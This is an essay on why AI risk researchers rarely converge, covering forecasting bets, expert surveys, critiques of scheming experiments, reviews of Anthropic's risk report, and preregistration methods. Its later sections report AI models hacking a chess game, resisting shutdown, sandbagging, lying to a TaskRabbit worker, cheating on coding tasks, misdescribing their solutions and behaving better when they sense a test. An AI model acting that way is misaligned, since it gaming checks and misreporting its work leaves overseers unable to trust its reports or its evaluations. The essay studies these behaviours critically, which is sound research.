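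Ngo then looked for a test on which they would disagree. He asked whether a language model might one day hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do so by paraphrasing arguments from the internet, without being able to do science. His view also didn't rule out AI-written papers passing peer review, since he didn't trust peer review. Ngo said this was not unreasonable but made it harder to find tests where their predictions differed.

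In September, Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. In November he added that he had put this incautiously, and that "would not be the least bit surprised" might be better than "expect". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, which counts against the first wording but not the second. He had also said that he would not be surprised by online companions with impressively humanlike conversation. These now exist, but he deserves little credit for that, because his statement would not have been wrong if they had never appeared.

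### Gravity, probability and bacteria

In a comment after the September conversation, which Shah and Yudkowsky's transcript reproduces, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was judging expected utility by the wrong standard. Newtonian gravity is a theory about the world, and it earned trust through predictions such as the existence of Neptune. Yudkowsky classed expected utility with probability theory, as a tool for reasoning that, like arithmetic, nobody expects to make such predictions. He said we should ask instead how we know that something in the world resembles the abstraction.

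Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. Yudkowsky's theory of goal-directed reasoning was in his own head, and to an outsider it might look no different from George Soros's theory of reflexivity. Ngo wanted predictions because, like bets, they help distinguish a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor.

Yudkowsky's distinction is a good one, but his argument is still subject to testing. Dice rolls can refute the claim that a particular die is fair, even though they can't refute probability theory. Similarly, the claim that training will produce systems that plan by maximizing expected utility is empirical, even if the mathematics of expected utility can't be refuted.

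John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used bacteria to try to make the kind of predictions Ngo wanted. A bacterium converts many substances into one another, and some of these reactions use up energy. Wentworth argued that if the bacterium uses its resources efficiently, we should be able to assign a value to every substance so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than the products.

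For example, suppose the cell can turn A into B or B into A, each time using energy worth e. If A and B are worth a and b to the cell, it should run the first reaction only if a + e ≤ b, and the second only if b + e ≤ a. Adding these gives 2e ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy is worth anything, so the cell should never run both at once. This is obvious without the theory, but the theory also makes the less obvious prediction that one set of values will work for hundreds of reactions together. Wentworth said he had seen no data on this and offered it as an advance prediction.

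Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, biologists would probably find that the cell was spending the energy on something useful that nobody had yet understood. Adam Shimi objected that this sounded as though people could keep the theory even if its prediction were false, and asked which observation could refute it. Wentworth replied that the fallback was also a prediction, and that if researchers examined the anomaly and found nothing new, it would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

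This excuse is like the Newtonian's appeal to an unseen planet. It is acceptable if someone says how long to search before giving up, but Wentworth did not. He also distinguishes using resources consistently from pursuing goals, and thinks either can occur without the other. Even a perfect result in bacteria would therefore leave open whether trained AI systems pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

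### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement with Paul Christiano, a less pessimistic alignment researcher. It concerned how soon AI would excel at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems. In November 2021, they estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest would perform at gold-medal level in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). They staked their credibility as forecasters, but no money.

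In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

He had calculated the stakes in advance in bits, using exactly 16% as Yudkowsky's figure. One bit of evidence doubles the odds.

| | An AI wins gold | No AI wins gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
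| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Ratio in the winner's favour | 2.0 | 1.095 |
| Credit to the winner, in bits | 1 | 0.13, or about 1/8 |
| Winner's share of trust, from an equal start | 67% | 52% |

The credits are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano had, whereas a failure would have surprised neither of them. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, so he would need about 20 independent bets like this one for an expected total of one bit. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure. If he had said 50%, he would have gained 2.6 bits from a gold and lost 0.9 from a failure.

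Yudkowsky's one-bit lead over Christiano may overstate how much the result should count in his favor. A commenter objected that neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. Christiano also believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. A public prediction market on the question stood at 58% early on, before one trader pushed it down to 40%. At 40%, the market would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits, a larger margin than his over Christiano.

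### What Christiano said he would change

Christiano also wrote down how much a gold medal would change his other beliefs, which few people in these debates have done so exactly. His probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI's abilities, would rise from 30% to maybe 50%. The first change doubles the odds, so he was treating the result as one bit of evidence about timing. The second multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is about 1.2 bits of evidence for a hard takeoff.

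Neither figure is a probability that AI will be misaligned. A gold medal is evidence about how soon and how suddenly powerful AI might arrive, but not about what goals it will have.

Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving it. This happened in 2025, when neither Google's model nor OpenAI's solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by his rule. He had warned that a gold could depend on luck, because an AI would have four attempts and some years' problems suit machines better than others.

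Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes that luck in detail. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates problems for difficulty. He rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a US national contest problem rated 30, and in 2024 its specialised AlphaProof system had solved an Olympiad problem rated 40. The gold medals therefore showed little about whether AI could solve harder problems than before. But Epoch AI saw progress in reliability, since each model had a single attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved.

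The bet still has some value because Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021, before the results that made the outcome much easier to predict by July 2025.

### Why there was only one bet

Christiano wanted more bets, including on events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could stake his reputation on a surprising prediction. The two found no other clean disagreement that would, in Christiano's words, "resolve before the end of days".

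Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, developers spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the salaries either, and thought developers would spend that much on a model only after people had faced the main danger from AI.

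He was willing to bet on the economy, but the bet would have been hard to settle. If Yudkowsky is right, the world will end before the economy ever doubles within four years. Yudkowsky could therefore win before 2045 only if the end was visibly close, and Christiano suggested paying him at that point, for instance if growth jumped from under 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano called these terms arbitrary and unsatisfying.

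## Whether too few risky tests explain the slow agreement

Christiano and Yudkowsky knew what they disagreed about and wanted to bet on it, but they found only one bet. Most people in the field have never even written down what they disagree about. Blaming a shortage of risky tests, as Meehl did for psychology, assumes that researchers really are slow to agree.

### How far apart researchers are

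In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but about 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The spread of answers does not appear to have narrowed either, since the share answering 10% or more was 48% in 2022, within the 2023 range.

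Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that surviving and gaining power are useful steps towards most goals, and the least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Some of the disagreement is therefore between people who have not considered the same arguments, and better experiments would not remove that part.

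Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved, a number of researchers and company leaders came to think the risk of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing down. But the incidents were not planned tests, and these changes of mind don't show whether the field as a whole is closer to agreement.

Researchers have agreed faster on narrower questions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, changed its mind about sparse autoencoders within a year. So agreement has been slow mostly on what future systems will do.

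### What each explanation predicts

If weak methods explain the slow agreement, views should converge wherever researchers run risky tests. If the subject itself explains it, we would expect researchers to keep disagreeing after such tests, or to be unable to design them.

The sparse autoencoder case fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. Risky tests are easiest to run on questions about existing models, and those questions would probably be easier to settle even without such tests. A fairer comparison would take a question about future systems, have people on both sides work hard to find good tests, and see how much those tests could change their views.

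The Forecasting Research Institute came close to doing this in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 22 participants disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The worried participants were all specialists in relevant fields, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

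Neither side changed its estimate much. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of their best questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of 20.

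This is the best evidence that the subject itself is hard to test, because motivated people on both sides looked for a decisive short-term test and did not find one. But it comes from only 22 people, and the question about copying and shutdown concerns what an AI could do, not what it would want to do. The two groups also disagreed much less about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%, so much of their disagreement may be about how soon such effects would occur.

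### Why good tests can leave people far apart

Even if such people had a strong test and agreed on how to read it, one result might not make them agree. Suppose a worrier starts at 20% and a sceptic at 0.12%. Both accept that a prediction would succeed 70% of the time if the worrier is right and 5% of the time if not, so each success multiplies their odds by 14.

| Successes in a row | Worrier | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
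|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 78% | 1.7% | 76 |
| 2 | 98% | 19% | 79 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77% | 23 |

The first success nearly quadruples the gap, although both people have responded correctly to the same evidence. The gap stays wide until the third success. Failures narrow it faster in this example, since three in a row would lower the worrier's probability to 0.8%.

So a lack of visible agreement after one good test doesn't show that the test was weak or that anyone was stubborn. People who start this far apart need several strong tests that are independent of one another, and the collaboration could not find even one.

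### Chimpanzees and scheming models

The case against the field's methods is strongest for research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at the AI Security Institute and take the risk seriously, so their criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the subject.

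A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected many such stories but did not work out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, most of them repeated requests for an orange. Nim might have been signing more or less at random until food arrived, and the earlier work had not ruled this out.

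Summerfield and colleagues find that studies of AI lack the same comparison. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. Any model that simply follows instructions would have done the same, but the researchers concluded that evaluators must take seriously the possibility that models hide their abilities. In another, models played chess against a very strong program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain innocently. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and those might just have been bad moves.

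Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems at all costs and to allow itself to be shut down. If the model sometimes keeps working, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose a control in which the model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it disobeys about as often in the control, the shutdown result shows only that models waver between conflicting instructions. A theory that models protect themselves would have to predict more disobedience about shutdown than about dessert, and a risky version would predict how much more.

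These studies don't estimate how probable the result would be "absent theory", as Meehl puts it, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Without that estimate, even a striking percentage might not be evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues also object to famous anecdotes, such as the widely repeated story that GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied about being blind. Retellings seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

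The criticism doesn't apply to the whole field, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge. Betley's experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, had good controls. But scheming is close to the centre of the argument about superintelligence, so weak experiments on it matter more than they would elsewhere.

### A safety claim that could hardly have failed

Companies also make claims about their own models, and outsiders have started to check how well the evidence supports them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low as of July. METR assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less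 credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The last point matters most. Suppose the methods would give a "low risk" result 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were higher. With these invented figures, a "low risk" result has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so it is weak evidence that the risk is low, even if that conclusion is correct.

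Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. They question how sensitive the methods were, but they did not find a hidden danger.

Part of the problem is how the claims are worded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes unknown severe misalignment in its argument headings as "very unlikely" overall, and as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on particular lines of evidence. One of those lines is experience with earlier models, which a critic like Yudkowsky would expect to look reassuring until the first model that could win against humans. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' claims are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove. Models may also have learned in training to do well on the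 benchmarks companies use to measure alignment. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them, before anyone tries to certify companies' claims.

A threshold set in advance should help, but it doesn't always produce agreement. Anthropic's early warning threshold for a different risk, that its models would automate AI research, seems to have left room for argument about whether the models had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data when it reached this view.

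### Subjects that change and notice the test

AI researchers are in some ways much luckier than Meehl's psychologists, who faced many difficulties, including ethical limits on their experiments. AI researchers can copy a model, run it thousands of times on the same question and change one part of its training. But they can't run a system that doesn't exist yet, so any forecast about superintelligence that relies on today's models needs the auxiliary assumption that what those models show will also hold for superintelligence. In its own assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

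Existing models don't stay current for long either. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) lists 20 general-purpose models that four companies released between August 2025 and May 2026, about one every two weeks. A developer may have replaced a model and kept the old one private before other groups can repeat a result, as with the Claude models in the sleeper agents experiment.

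Small changes in set-up can matter as much as a change of model. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A theory of anchoring in AI would have to predict when the effect reverses. Meehl had the same problem with correlations that change between Duluth and Tucson.

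The difficulty most particular to AI is that a model may behave differently when it notices a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model regarded a situation as a test, and a judge then scored how much this shaped its choices. The score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, so nobody knows in which direction to correct the audit's results, or by how much.

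One experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

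peralice calls the work very tentative, and Summerfield's objection applies to it too, because a model might read the extra line as an instruction to behave. It also tells the model about the test, whereas the worry is that models work this out for themselves. Even so, the result makes a low cheating rate in an obvious test hard to interpret. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, and in some tests it described its own solutions falsely, which at first led peralice to suspect that the automatic graders had made mistakes.

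Better methods can reduce some of these difficulties. peralice measured an effect of test awareness by changing a single line. Models seldom classify OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests. But better methods can't give researchers a superintelligence to study, so most of the remaining difficulties are ones that matter to the argument between pessimists and optimists.

### Exploring before testing

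Another view is that alignment research is too young for either explanation, and that researchers should stop testing hypotheses before they are ready. Anne Scheel and colleagues made this case for psychology in their 2021 paper *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*. They accept Meehl's criticism but draw a different lesson from it. A hypothesis test is informative only if sound reasoning connects the theory to the measurement. That reasoning requires clear concepts, valid measures and some knowledge of where an effect holds, which researchers get by describing, exploring and measuring. If they test a hypothesis without this groundwork, nobody can tell what a failure means.

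The hot mess paper measured variance precisely, but critics disputed whether variance had much to do with incoherence. Researchers compared sparse autoencoders for years on benchmarks that barely distinguished good dictionaries from bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues say that scheming has a definition but that there is no agreement on what would count as evidence of it. Exploration has also led to discoveries, such as emergent misalignment, which Betley's team found while working on something else.

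This is a good argument for exploring, but it doesn't justify drawing strong conclusions from exploratory work. A study that shows what models sometimes do in an elaborate story is useful as exploration but misleading when people cite it as evidence of what models tend to do. Vaccaro offers a practical answer to the worry that registration would prevent lucky discoveries. Researchers can explore freely if they label the work as exploratory, then register a separate study to confirm what they find.

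Risky predictions also don't always require mature concepts. Testing OpenAI's preregistered GPT-5.4 forecasts took only a grader and a count of flagged replies, and some of the forecasts clearly failed. The exploration-first view has no criterion for when exploration is finished, so it can be used to excuse a lack of testing indefinitely. Someone who says that "scheming" is not ready for testing should therefore be able to say which measure is missing.

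### What preregistration fixes

Running one more experiment on a language model can take seconds and cost pennies, so a researcher can try many prompts and models and report only the combination that worked. If models showed no anchoring at all, about 120 of Vaccaro's 2,430 combinations would still give a significant result at the usual 5% level by chance. Someone could pick three of these from different companies' models and present them as a finding that holds across the industry.

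Vaccaro proposes a registration form for such experiments. Researchers record the exact model versions, the full wording of prompts, the settings, the statistical tests and the rules for discarding unusable answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Plans can include branches, such as making the task easier if pilot accuracy is below 20%, as long as researchers include the rule in the registration.

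The economist John Horton and colleagues doubted the point of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense used to limit how many versions anyone could try. That seems right, but the model already exists, so a researcher can run the whole experiment in private and register it afterwards, which is seldom a problem in psychology. Vaccaro asks researchers to confirm on a form that they have not started collecting data, but a dishonest researcher can lie.

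Thomas and colleagues close this gap by registering a procedure for a model that nobody has yet. A researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released. The median wait for such a model would have been about 10 days.

To test the idea, the researchers tried to get false answers to two questions whose answers were known. They asked models which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none) and on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories (neither, on average). They used 11 set-ups, some with slanted prompts, and counted a false effect if models labelled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it didn't produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for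 the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets.

The diet result is less impressive than it looks. In the published figures, only about 24% of all valid runs reached the 53% mark, so a set-up picked at random would have failed on about 76% of models. A set-up that had just produced a false effect failed on the next model 73% of the time. The protocol therefore removed the cheat's advantage but left roughly the usual chance of a false result, which was high because 53 out of 100 is easy to reach by luck. For the reviews, however, false effects carried over more often than usual, in 26% of cases compared with about 12% of all runs.

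Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered the set-ups, thresholds and rules on 25 March 2026. Six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, the first model that qualified. Seven set-ups had produced false effects on the model before it, and six of them failed on Grok. But the list of what they registered includes no predicted number of failures. At the usual rates, between five and six of the seven would have failed anyway, so the result agrees with the earlier ones but does not test them severely.

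### Where the number is still missing

Preregistration establishes when researchers made a prediction, but the prediction can still be broad. Vaccaro's form calls for a rule for interpreting the result, which can be a significance threshold or a minimum effect size, so "agents will cheat more" would be acceptable. Canale's registered rules likewise had a label for every possible exponent.

Suppose researchers register the hypothesis that agents cheat more after they see a teammate's cheating accepted, and the rate of cheating rises from 5% to 90% (both figures are invented). A rise that large would be very unlikely to result from luck or from searching through many analyses. But with enough agents in the experiment, the hypothesis would also have passed if the rate had risen only to 15%. A theory of why agents copy one another should predict a figure for the rise and how that figure changes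 with a new model or a larger team.

Registering for the next model would suit predictions of this kind, but researchers would have to state in the registration what the theory predicts will change. In Thomas's tasks the right answer was the same for every model, so an effect that vanished had never been real. Alignment research measures the model's behaviour itself, so an effect can also vanish because the next model really is different.

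peralice's result could be the starting point. The line about the benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths and Fable 5.1's by about 7%. Someone who thinks models are getting better at acting on signs of a test could register a cut of at least two-thirds for Anthropic's next model, in several different tasks. Someone who thinks Fable 5.2's result was a quirk of one task could register a cut of less than a fifth. They would also need to fix a minimum cheating rate without the line, because a model that never cheats would tell them nothing.
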